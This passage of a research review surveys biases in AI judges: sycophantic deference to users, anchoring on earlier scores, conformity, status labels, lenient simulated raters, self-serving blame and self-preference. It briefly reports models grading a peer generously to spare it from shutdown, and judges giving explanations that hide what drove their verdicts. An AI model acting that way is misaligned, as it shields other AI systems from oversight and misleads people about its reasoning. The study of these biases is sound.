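| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% | 16.3% |

GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern, and DeepSeek's difference could be due to chance. The rival argument always comes last in a follow-up, so a preference for the latest text may explain part of the gap. All eight models date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may behave differently.

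Detailed reasoning was persuasive even when it was wrong. When the follow-up contained only the wrong answer, in neutral wording, models gave up a right one 16.4 percent of the time. This rose to 34.3 percent when the follow-up included half of the rival's reasoning and 45.2 percent when it included all of it. A good judge needs some of this sensitivity to argument. With the full reasoning, models gave up wrong answers 66.4 percent of the time, more often than right ones. In a sample of 319 cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the rival's reasoning slightly better than the original where models had switched, and worse where they hadn't.

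The models' reaction to the sentence "The answer should be C" is harder to defend. The sentence gives no reasons, yet the models abandoned a right answer 75.7 percent of the time after seeing it, far more often than after the neutral message with the same content. But the neutral message also included an instruction to take the earlier analysis into account, which may have helped the models keep their answers. A model might also read "should be" as a correction from someone who has the answer key.

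Kim and Khashabi's figures also show when challenges do damage. If g is the share of answers that are right to begin with, w the share of right answers the model gives up and c the share of wrong answers it corrects, then

$$\text{accuracy after the challenge} = g(1-w) + (1-g)\,c$$

With g at 50 percent, roughly as in the experiment, "The answer should be C" raises accuracy to about 59 percent, the full reasoning to 61 percent and the side-by-side comparison to 62 percent. If the model is instead right 90 percent of the time, the user always disagrees and the other rates stay the same, accuracy falls to 31 percent with "The answer should be C", 56 percent with the full reasoning and 68 percent with the side-by-side comparison. A strong model would probably keep easy right answers more often than these rates assume, but it also starts with far more right answers that it could abandon.

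Repeating the challenge lowers accuracy further. Liu, Akalin and colleagues (2025), in *TRUTH DECAY*, repeatedly questioned three small models about their answers. On a test with ten options per question, Llama 3.1 8B was right 31.8 percent of the time after one "are you sure" challenge, 9.1 percent after three and 4.2 percent after seven. Random guessing would score 10 percent, so the model was abandoning right answers and mostly not returning to them, rather than simply becoming confused.

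### Earlier scores left in the prompt

Systems that revise work in rounds often keep the last round's score in the judge's prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note giving an attempt number and an earlier score. They drew the earlier score at random from values below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text, but the judges could not detect this.

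Seven of the eight judges gave lower marks when they saw the note. The drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 with no note, 4.80 when told only that the text was a revision and 4.36 when it also saw an earlier score. Whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference, so GPT-4.1 seems to have reacted to the news that the text had failed before more than to the score itself. On a summary, however, its mark rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score. The experiment used only failing scores, so it can't show whether a high one would inflate the marks.

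Wrong labels had a similar effect on real data. A company's system had sorted marketing messages into three classes, and people had checked the results. GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 messages that the system had misclassified. It corrected 21.6 percent of them when it didn't see the system's label, and 11.3 percent when it did. On another 219 messages, it was right about 167 without a label. When Kapetanovic and colleagues added a false label, 17 of those 167 verdicts changed to match it. It could be reasonable for the judge to give weight to a label, since an earlier verdict is normally useful evidence. But the designer knows how poor the earlier verdicts are, and can better decide whether the judge should see them.

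### Other agents' answers in view

When several AI agents work on a problem together, a judge may see the whole discussion along with the final answer. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) tested how this affects the judge's scores in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*. A model answered a factual question in a few sentences, read six invented replies under people's names and answered again. Judges then rated the truthfulness of the second answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing the replies and once with them. The answer was the same both times, so any consistent change in the score came from the judge.

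Four small open models served as both answerers and judges on 500 questions from each of three tests. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini also judged answers from one of them, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Guerra and colleagues modelled each rating with

$$\mu = \alpha_j(\theta_i - \beta_j) + \gamma_j d_i$$

θ is the quality of the answer, β is the judge's severity and α is how strongly its ratings follow quality. A larger μ makes a high rating more likely. The last term applies only when the judge sees the replies. In that term, d is +1 if all six replies are correct, −1 if all six make the same wrong claim and 0 if they are evenly split. The sensitivity, γ, is positive for a judge that rates answers higher when the replies are correct and lower when they are wrong.

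| Judge | γ on TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.64 | +0.32 | +0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
| GPT-4o | −0.10 | | |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.17 | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.45 |

If an answer on TruthfulQA has a 50 percent chance of scoring at least 4 when the judge sees no replies, Mistral's γ implies a 65 percent chance when the judge sees six correct replies and 35 percent when it sees six wrong ones. Gemma's γ implies the opposite pattern, with 42 percent for correct replies and 58 percent for wrong ones. The figures for the two GPT models come from separate calculations, so only their direction is comparable with the others. An average over these judges could be near zero even though most of them react to the replies.

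γ is not a clear measure of conformity, because the formula ignores whether the answer agrees with the replies. If six people are wrong, a conforming judge should mark down an answer that contradicts them and mark up one that repeats their claim. The audit included both kinds of answer, because the wrong replies had persuaded some of the answering models. Gemma's negative γ could therefore mean that it rewarded answers for repeating the group's claim, or that a sound answer looked better to it next to six bad replies. Scoring the two kinds of answer separately would help to distinguish these explanations. The formula also has no term for a judge that becomes more generous whenever it sees a discussion, so the audit doesn't measure that form of inflation.

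A judge that doesn't know the facts can also reasonably give the replies some weight. Without an answer key, the four open models gave correct answers a 4 or 5 only 73.3 percent of the time. Agreement among six people would normally be useful evidence for such a judge, but here all six replies repeated the same claim.

In half the trials, one of the six people also had a title such as "team leader". The title strongly affected the answering models when all six replies were wrong. A classifier estimated how far the models' final TruthfulQA answers supported the wrong claim, and its estimates averaged 25.5 percent without a title and 39.7 percent with one. When the replies were correct or mixed, the title made little difference.

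### Expert, human, AI, unknown

Labels of status can also sway the judge. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two answers and give a short reason. The researchers added a line about each answer after the pair, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author", then swapped the labels and asked again. They used 100 pairs of explanations from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories, and measured how much more often a judge chose the first text when it carried the favoured label.

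The judges tended to prefer work labelled as human to work labelled as a language model's, and either of those to work from an unknown source. When choosing between explanations, GPT-4o also preferred experts to other humans. The "expert" label added 18 points against "unknown", while "human" added 7. For stories, swapping the "human" and "LLM" labels shifted verdicts by anywhere from 7 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 45 (Gemma 3). For explanations, the shifts were often only 6 or 7 points. Gender labels had no consistent effect but also shifted verdicts by up to 6 points, so a shift of that size in one model could be noise. The main evidence for the ranking is that different models leaned the same way.

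These shifts look much larger than those in numeric scores, which similar labels changed by less than one percent. Much of the difference may come from asking judges to choose between texts rather than score them. A slight preference is enough to reverse a judge's choice between two texts of similar quality, but it would hardly change a mark out of ten.

The judges' explanations almost never mentioned these labels. No judge mentioned the human, AI or unknown source labels in more than 2 percent of its explanations. Claude 3 Haiku's choice of story moved by 71 points depending on which story was labeled as written in 2025 and which in 1950, yet none of its explanations mentioned the dates. The prompt asked for the choice before the reason, so the reason may be a justification made up afterwards.

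The opposite mismatch also occurred. The author's ethnicity appeared in 46 percent of Qwen3's explanations of factual answers, although swapping the ethnicity labels changed its verdicts by only 3 points. A judge's explanation is therefore poor evidence of whether a label affected its verdict, and swapping the labels is a better check.

Like an opinion, a label can be informative. An expert's explanation of a scientific question is more likely to be right than a stranger's, so a judge that can't check the facts has some reason to prefer it. This reason is weaker for short stories, which the judge can assess from the text, yet labels shifted the scores for stories more on average.

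### From conversation to instruction

*Pander Score* makes it possible to compare deference across newer models. Its 349 claims range from nutrition to history, and each comes with about 32 prompts from users who seem to doubt it, believe it or have no opinion. Two language models estimate how likely the user seems to think the claim is (v) and how likely the reply makes it sound (c). A line fitted to each claim then gives the slope β:

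$$\mathrm{logit}(c) = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{logit}(v)$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and the score is the average slope times 100. The researchers chose claims about which users are unlikely to know anything new, and dropped prompts that contained new evidence, so that the score would not count justified updating.

Suppose a model would put a claim at 50 percent for a neutral user. When the user's apparent belief goes from 20 to 80 percent, a model with a score of 28 goes from about 40 to 60 percent. With a score of 70, it goes from about 27 to 73 percent. These were the results for the flagship models of August 2026:

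| Model | In conversation | When given an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
| Kimi K3 | +7 | +24 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
| Inkling | +18 | +45 |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |

A score near zero can hide deference on particular subjects. Claude Fable 5 averages +1 overall, but it scores +17 on moral claims, +11 on paranormal claims and −8 on contested social science. A low score also doesn't guarantee good judgment, since a model that ignored real evidence would get one too.

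All 18 models in the full test deferred more when the user gave them a task. *Pander Score* attributes this to the way an instruction can take a claim for granted instead of putting it up for discussion. In one example, a doctor states that a patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and asks for a report in favour of discharge. A model that simply does as asked will write as if the patient were safe, even if it would have questioned this in conversation. The score includes only instructions where an accurate answer clearly matters to the user, so complying with a request for one-sided debating points doesn't count against a model. A model doesn't have to refuse a task to avoid deferring. When a user asked for a sign containing an exaggerated health statistic, Grok 4.6 repeated the number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected one.

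The exact size of the increase is uncertain because one of the two models that estimated the probabilities produced instruction scores between 6 and 34 points higher than the other, although the ranking of the tested models hardly changed. The researchers also tested claims about the world, not marks for work. Still, "Write feedback explaining why this essay deserves a 9" takes a mark for granted in the same way, and would probably get a more generous assessment than "What does this essay deserve?"

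### A test with two self-ratings

Anyone with access to a chatbot can measure its deference. The user starts with a conversation in which the chatbot has scored a piece of work near the middle of the scale, such as a 6, and makes three copies of it. In the first copy, the user replies, "I'd give this a 9. Please score it again." In the second, the user sends the same message with a 3 instead of a 9. In the third, the user asks only for a new score, because the chatbot may change its score just from being asked twice.

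Suppose the new marks are 7.2 after the claim of 9, 5.4 after the claim of 3 and 6.0 with no claim. The shifts are +1.2 and −0.6. The mark therefore moves by (7.2 − 5.4)/(9 − 3) = 0.3 points for each point in the self-rating. Comparing the two shifts also shows what kind of claim the judge responds to:

| Shift after "9" | Shift after "3" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| +1.2 | −1.2 | The judge follows claims in both directions |
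| +1.2 | 0 | It follows only claims that favour the user |
| 0 | −1.2 | It gives weight only to self-criticism |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | Any mention of a score makes it stricter |

Researchers couldn't distinguish the first two rows if they tested only the high rating. They could mistake the last row for deference if they tested only the low rating, which is the problem with Kapetanovic and colleagues' failing scores.

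A rise in the score after a self-rating of 9 is more suspicious than a drop after a self-rating of 3. Many authors would praise their work whether or not it was good, while fewer would call good work poor, so a low self-rating is usually better evidence of quality. A judge that updated properly would therefore change its score more for the 3 than for the 9. A larger change for the 9 is hard to explain as updating and easy to explain as sycophancy. But a large drop after the 3 can also do harm, because it would penalize students who are modest or lack confidence.

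Replacing "I'd give this" with "Another reader gave this" shows how much of each shift depends on the claim coming from the author. Each of these comparisons needs more than one essay. If the shifts vary between pieces of work with a standard deviation of 1 point, an average over 20 pieces is accurate to within about 0.4 points.

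## Rating a conversation partner or teammate

Suppose a judge exchanges twenty messages with an agent to sort out a refund and then rates the agent's performance. Even though the agent has made no claim about how well it did, the judge may rate it too highly because they worked together.

A language model may be asked to rate a partner it has just talked to or worked with. Developers who test a customer-service agent on simulated customers can ask those customers afterwards how satisfied they were. Researchers have models play patients or clients who rate a trainee counsellor or an AI therapist. In a team of agents, one may plan a task and another carry it out, and either may review the other's work.

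### Simulated customers as raters

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares simulated customers with real people in detail. It uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent changes flight bookings or handles shop orders while following company policy. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers on 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They also had 31 simulators play the customers on the same tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

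After each conversation, the human customer filled in a survey about the agent. GPT-5.1 answered the same questions about the same conversations. On average, it rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did for human-likeness and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use it again, but 0.15 points lower for task success. Other models generally showed a similar pattern.

These differences are hard to compare because the questions had scales of different lengths. Human-likeness had three possible answers (no, partially and yes), so 1.11 points is more than half of the scale. Willingness to reuse had five answers, so 0.83 points is about a fifth of the scale. For the overall score, GPT-5.1's excess was 18 percent of the scale, or roughly 0.7 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

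GPT-5.1 rated task success slightly lower than people did, but its ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, because people may have been too generous. τ-bench automatically checks whether the agent left the database in the right state, and people rated 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed this check as successful. A customer can't see the database and may believe an agent that wrongly says it has processed a refund. However, the check can reject an acceptable alternative solution, and later audits found faults in some of the tasks.

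The ratings of human-likeness and reuse show that GPT-5.1 is lenient when it answers on a customer's behalf. They don't show that taking part in a conversation raises a score, because GPT-5.1 was rating recorded conversations between the agent and people. The people who took part gave lower scores than GPT-5.1 did.

### Easy conversations and generous ratings

A simulated customer can also improve an agent's results before rating anything. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, the agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with human customers and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated ones. In one task, a human trying to return an air purifier gave details in fragments, was unsure which order it was in, and took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The human replied "Wrong reservation" and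 repeated it, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

An easy customer and a generous rater both produce high ratings, but for different reasons. Suppose, in an invented example, that people give their own conversations with an agent an average of 3.4 out of 5, and simulated customers give theirs 4.6. To find out where the extra 1.2 points come from, a researcher has the simulator's model rate the people's conversations as well, and it gives them 4.1. The gap then splits into two parts:

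$$4.6 - 3.4 = (4.6 - 4.1) + (4.1 - 3.4) = 0.5 + 0.7$$

The model and the people rated the same conversations, so the 0.7-point gap between their ratings reflects the model's generosity. The 0.5-point gap is between one model's ratings of two sets of conversations, and probably reflects how much more smoothly the simulated ones went.

How easy the customer is and how generously the rater scores need separate measurements because they lead to different mistakes. A high rating from an easy customer may be accurate for that conversation but a poor forecast of how the agent will do with the public. A generous rater scores too high even when the customer is a real, difficult person. Recalibrating the ratings would not make the conversations harder, and a more demanding customer could still give inflated ratings.

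But simulated customers aren't easier than people on every task. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks according to how often GPT-4o had completed them in five runs with a simulated customer. They took three tasks at each of six success rates, from 0 to 100 percent, so the average was 50 percent by design. With participants in the United States, GPT-4o's average was 45.2 percent. On the tasks it had completed 60 percent of the time with the simulator, it succeeded 39.0 percent of the time with people. On those it had never completed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time.

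Chance explains part of that last result. A task with a true success rate of 20 percent will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the tasks in the hardest group were probably there through bad luck. Chance is less likely to explain the drop from 60 to 39 percent. GPT-4o averaged about 68 percent on all the retail tasks, so a repeat of the test should, if anything, have scored above 60. But three tasks per level are too few to show how general the pattern is.

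The choice of simulator also affects the agent's success rate. When Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent fixed and changed only the model that played the customer, success on all 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Success also varied among human customers. On the 18 chosen tasks, the agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with White participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4 percent with Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. A simulator that matches one group of customers can therefore still be easier for the agent than another group. This study measured only the agent's success, not whether the simulators rated it generously.

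The problem may be worse when the customer has a real decision to make. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulators with 2,790 real sales conversations that had verified purchase outcomes. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for real ones. The paper calls the simulated customers "an easy, biased population" and finds them least realistic for customers who decide not to buy. Those customers are presumably also the most likely to leave a bad rating.

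Telling a simulator to be difficult doesn't reliably solve this. In a small test on 50 tasks, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* asked GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. The model became less polite, which made it more like the human customers, but it also expressed uncertainty about twice as often as they did. Its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the paper's 100-point index.

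### Simulated patients and clients

In counselling, the client's view of the relationship is a standard measure of quality. One common questionnaire is the short Working Alliance Inventory. *CARE* (2026) describes its 12 items as covering whether client and counsellor agree on the goals of therapy, whether both believe the tasks will help, and how strong their bond is. The client's and counsellor's versions are nearly identical, so both can assess the same relationship.

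Some research has found that language models can answer such questionnaires sensibly. In *Assessing Motivational Interviewing Sessions with AI-Generated Patient Simulations*, Yosef, Zisquit and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 play 96 patients with a smoking or weight problem. Each patient talked to three AI therapists, prompted to be poor, average and expert. The model's ratings of satisfaction and alliance clearly separated the three levels. A clinical psychologist on the research team rated 30 sessions without knowing the therapist's level, and the model's scores correlated with the psychologist's at 0.65 for satisfaction and 0.84 for alliance.

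This is evidence of good discrimination, but the test was easy because the prompt for the poor therapist told it to be judgmental and to lack empathy. It is weaker evidence about inflation, because adding a point to every session's score would leave both correlations unchanged. The psychologist also noticed that the simulated patients stayed courteous when the therapist was dismissive or offensive. Like the obliging customers, they may have made a bad session look better than it would have been with a real person.

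The ratings also weren't ordinary participant ratings, because a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 filled in the patient's questionnaires after each session. Yosef and colleagues gave it the transcript and told it that it was "a professional therapist".

*Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) did put the model in the client's role, but here too the rater had taken no part in the conversation. Four models each read transcripts of 300 counselling sessions between people, 213 of high quality and 87 of low quality, then took on the client's problems and personality to complete questionnaires about the session. The models' scores for the session's outcome and for the alliance separated good sessions from poor ones, most clearly with Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B. Their scores for how positive the client felt did not, which may be reasonable,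 because useful therapy can be uncomfortable.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues then had simulated clients talk to AI therapists and rate them. The AI therapists' alliance scores were comparable to those of the human therapists in the high-quality sessions. This comparison is hard to interpret because the human therapists worked with real clients and the AI therapists with simulated ones. If the simulated clients were more willing to open up, the AI therapists would score well even with a fair rater.

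Neither study had ratings from real clients of the same sessions, so neither can show whether a real client would also have given a 4 out of 5 where a simulated client did. *The Average Patient* (2026) argues more broadly that tests of simulated clients measure whether a transcript looks plausible to a rater and don't compare the answers item by item with those of real respondents. It made its own comparison on psychiatric questionnaires and found a deviation that didn't show in the distribution of total scores.

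### The participant and the outsider

In the invented example, the simulated customers had taken part in the conversations they rated 4.6, but the model behind them had only read the conversations it rated 4.1. Some of the 0.5-point gap could therefore come from taking part. To test this, a researcher would have the participating model and a copy that didn't take part score the same transcript.

For a language model, taking part is a matter of what the prompt contains. A model that has played a customer sees the conversation with the customer's messages marked as its own. A fresh copy can read exactly the same words as a document about two other parties. Their scores could differ because of that format or because one of them has the role of customer, so the test needs a version in between. The average scores out of ten might be:

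| Who rates the agent | What the prompt contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | The conversation, with the customer's messages marked as the model's own | 8.1 |
| A fresh copy in the customer's role | The transcript and the words "You were the customer" | 7.8 |
| A fresh copy as outsider | The transcript of "a customer and an agent" | 7.2 |

In this case, 0.6 of the 0.9 points would come from the role and 0.3 from having the conversation in the model's own history. All three raters need the customer's original instructions. Otherwise the outsider might not know the customer wanted a refund to a card, and so miss the agent's mistake in issuing a voucher. If the participant wrote private reasoning during the conversation, the researcher should remove it before the rating or show it to all three raters.

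No published study seems to have made this comparison. Yosef and colleagues used a rater similar to the third, and Wang, Xiao and colleagues used one similar to the second, but their scores can't be compared because the sessions and questionnaires were different.

In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026) had pairs of models talk as friends or as a couple. The model that opened the conversation then rated its partner from 1 to 5 on questions such as how well understood it had felt, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 assessed the same dialogues as outside judges. The participants rated friends higher than romantic partners, while the outside judges did the reverse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that outside judges focus on the visible quality of the replies, while participants focus on what they expect from the relationship. But the two groups answered different questions and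 were mostly different models, and either difference could also explain the disagreement.

Participants in that study rated their satisfaction with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 3.79 on average, but at only 2.37 when a prompt gave that model an emotionally distant style. Even if taking part in a conversation affects a model's ratings, the model can still give a cold partner lower scores.

*Beyond Self-Reports* (Huang and Hadfi, 2025) also comes close to testing whether a relationship biases ratings. In it, copies of GPT-4o played relatives, friends or colleagues of other copies with assigned personalities, talked to them, and then rated their personalities. Relatives rated their partners as more agreeable than colleagues did, and colleagues rated theirs as slightly more conscientious than relatives and friends did. The relationship may have biased these ratings, but each pair had its own conversations.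 A model may well have behaved more warmly with a cousin than with a co-worker, in which case both ratings could be right. Having an outsider rate each transcript would have distinguished between these explanations.

Research on people gives some reason to expect raters to favour their partners. Huang and Hadfi cite a review of personality ratings in which people's descriptions of themselves differed little on average from descriptions by others who knew them, whereas strangers were more critical. But friends also know more about each other than strangers do, and people choose their friends, so the human evidence doesn't separate favour from these other explanations either.

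Even if the participant did give higher scores than the outsider, its scores could be the more accurate ones, because it may know better what it needed. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four AI judges tried to predict which parts of personalised research reports the real users had liked. They did no better than a rule that always guesses the more common answer. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) measures outside judges against participants' own reports of how well a conversation went. The argument for trusting the participant is weaker for a simulated customer, because its needs exist only in its instructions, which an outsider can also read.

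### Teammates and failed jobs

The closest design to the missing comparison comes from research on blame. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to write 200 records of jobs that failed for unclear reasons. In half of them, an agent had worked for a human user, whose instructions might have been vague, and in the other half it had carried out another AI agent's plan. Each tested model read every record twice, once as the agent reflecting on its own work and once as an outside auditor. Each time, the model had to decide whether the agent was at fault or something external was, such as its instructions or the environment.

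Models blamed something external this often:

| Model | Working for a person: as the agent | As an auditor | Working with an AI planner: as the agent | As an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 1% | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 6% | 57% | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20% | 4% | 63% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15% | 4% | 61% | 38% |
| QwQ 32B | 23% | 8% | 68% | 47% |
| Qwen3 4B | 45% | 20% | 65% | 39% |

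Every model shifted blame away from the agent when it was in the agent's role. Some verdicts would have changed on a second reading anyway, but chance changes should go in both directions, and these went mostly one way. With GPT-5.1 and the AI planner, being in the agent's role moved blame away from the agent in 23 verdicts and towards it in only 3.

This suggests that an agent that takes part in a task could give its teammate a lower score. If the task fails and the agent blames the plan, it will presumably rate the planner more harshly than an outsider would. The models were much less likely to blame something other than the agent when it had worked for a person. GPT-5.1 did so in only 5 of 100 cases, so a human partner may escape blame that an AI teammate would receive. Both inferences are tentative, because the external causes included more than the partner and the models weren't asked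 for a score. The models had also only been told that they were the agent and hadn't done the work themselves.

A judge may instead grade generously because of what a low grade would lead to. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study, found that models graded a trusted peer more generously when a low grade would get it shut down, and a later replication found that they treated human colleagues similarly. Researchers testing whether working together raises scores should therefore include both failed and successful jobs, and tell the judge that nothing depends on the grade.

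## Inflated ratings of the judge's own work

Developers often have a language model rate its own work, for example when a coding agent reviews a change it has just written. Models frequently give their own work higher marks than other models' work, and researchers have offered three explanations. The judge may recognise its own writing and favour it. It may favour any writing familiar to it, including its own. Or its work may deserve the higher mark.

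The evidence for recognition as a cause comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who found, according to Chae and colleagues, that the better a model was at identifying its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text. Differences in ability could produce the same correlation, since a stronger model may be better both at telling texts apart and at writing them.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) attribute self-preference to familiarity instead. Their measure is perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text:

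$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

N is the number of words or word parts in the text, and p_i is the probability the model gives the i-th one after reading those before it. If the model gives every word a probability of one in five, the perplexity is 5. Models write by choosing words to which they assign a high probability, so a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. If low perplexity alone explained the inflated ratings, the judge would overrate equally predictable text by someone else just as much.

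### Wrong answers the judge finds convincing

On tasks with known answers, researchers can check whether a model's high rating of its own work is deserved. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs. The models that did best on the tasks also chose their own answers most often, with correlations of about 0.8. Most of that preference was justified. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, 97 percent of Qwen2.5 72B's votes for its own answers were correct.

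But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, Qwen2.5 72B still chose its own answer 86 percent of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose its answer is the right one in 96 of 100 comparisons where only one answer is right. If it chooses its own answer in all 96 and in 86 percent of the other four, about 97 percent of those choices are correct, even though it misses most of its own mistakes.

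Some of the 86 percent may reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than favouritism. To control for difficulty, Roytburg and colleagues used the judge's votes for other models' wrong answers. They applied this control to the experiments of four earlier papers, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Their estimate that uncertainty accounts for about 90 percent of measured self-preference is an average over these experiments. In 44 percent of the experiments, the judge showed either no extra preference for its own answers or a preference against them.

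The average covers very different results:

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over votes for other models' inferior answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Mathematics | 48.1% | −1.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Multiple choice | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple choice | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

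For mathematics, the control reduced self-preference by 99 percent on average. That average includes reductions of more than 100 percent for models that voted for their own wrong answers less often than for other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5 72B kept more than a third of its measured self-preference, but its figure is based on only 20 problems.

Another model's wrong answer may contain a different mistake, which could make it less convincing to the judge. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where both models had given the same wrong answer. The results were similar but noisier, so some of the remaining preference probably does come from judges favouring their own work. That preference was generally stronger in larger models. The judges were all models from 2025 or earlier, so the 90 percent estimate may be too high for today's stronger models.

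### Story ideas with no writing style

Recognition and familiarity are hard to separate in prose, because a judge may respond to the writer's style in either case. Chae and colleagues avoided this problem by having models choose story elements from a fixed list instead of writing. The list held 200 one-sentence constraints on events, characters, settings or style, and each of the ten models picked 20 of them, 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 selections without labels, from 1 to 7, for originality, coherence, tellability (whether the story would be worth telling) and dimensionality (how far the elements depend on one another).

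Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. The difference was statistically clear for Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6 35B rated their own selections lower, and that difference was just as clear. After adjusting for quality and severity with the mixed-effects model, the average self-preference was only +0.18 points, and practically zero excluding the two judges that barely distinguished between selections.

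When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let self-preference differ between them, they again found no significant average effect. Self-preference varied widely, however, with standard deviations of 0.41 to 0.63 points. Some judges may therefore overrate their own selections by half a point while others underrate theirs.

In a second experiment, the judges scored selections again under the label "your own selection" or "another language model", with each label true half the time. The judges' own selections averaged 4.92 when labelled as their own and 4.50 when labelled as another model's. Other models' selections averaged 4.91 and 4.48. Labelling a selection as the judge's own therefore raised its score by about 0.4 points. The true source made almost no difference, as expected, because the judges had scored both groups of selections about equally when blind.

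| Judge | Blind: own minus others' | Change from blind score: "your own selection" | Change from blind score: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
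| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

Averaged over the ten judges, the label "your own selection" raised scores by 0.15 points and "another language model" lowered them by 0.28. Only about a third of the gap between the two labels was therefore inflation, and the rest was a penalty for other models. The two judges that had marked their own selections down in blind scoring still gave higher scores to work labeled as their own, so a judge can respond differently to the label than to the work itself.

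The label had more effect on originality and dimensionality (0.53 and 0.57 points) than on coherence and tellability (0.29 and 0.32). Chae and colleagues also tested the label on 90 research proposals written by the ten models, after a separate model evened out their style. On a ten-point scale, the judge's own label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24 compared with the other label, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. As a share of the scale, the overall effect was about a third as large as for the story constraints.

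These results are evidence against familiarity as an explanation for the label effect, because changing a label doesn't change how familiar the work is. They are weaker evidence about familiarity in ordinary writing, because no judge saw its own phrasing. Chae and colleagues point out that each model should have found its own characteristic pattern of choices familiar, but a preference for certain story elements may be much weaker than one for certain words.

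### The judge's own earlier turn

A label is not the only way to indicate that work is the judge's own. A chat transcript also marks messages as the model's or the user's. *Self-Attribution Bias* tested whether the judge's ratings depend on which of these turns the work appears in.

The main experiment used SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that check each solution. A model wrote a patch (a change to the code) and rated its correctness in the same reply, in its next reply, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared in the user's message. The researchers then compared how well the ratings in the three formats separated patches that passed the tests from those that failed.

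Their measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC fell from 0.99 in a new conversation to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the patch and rating were in the same reply.

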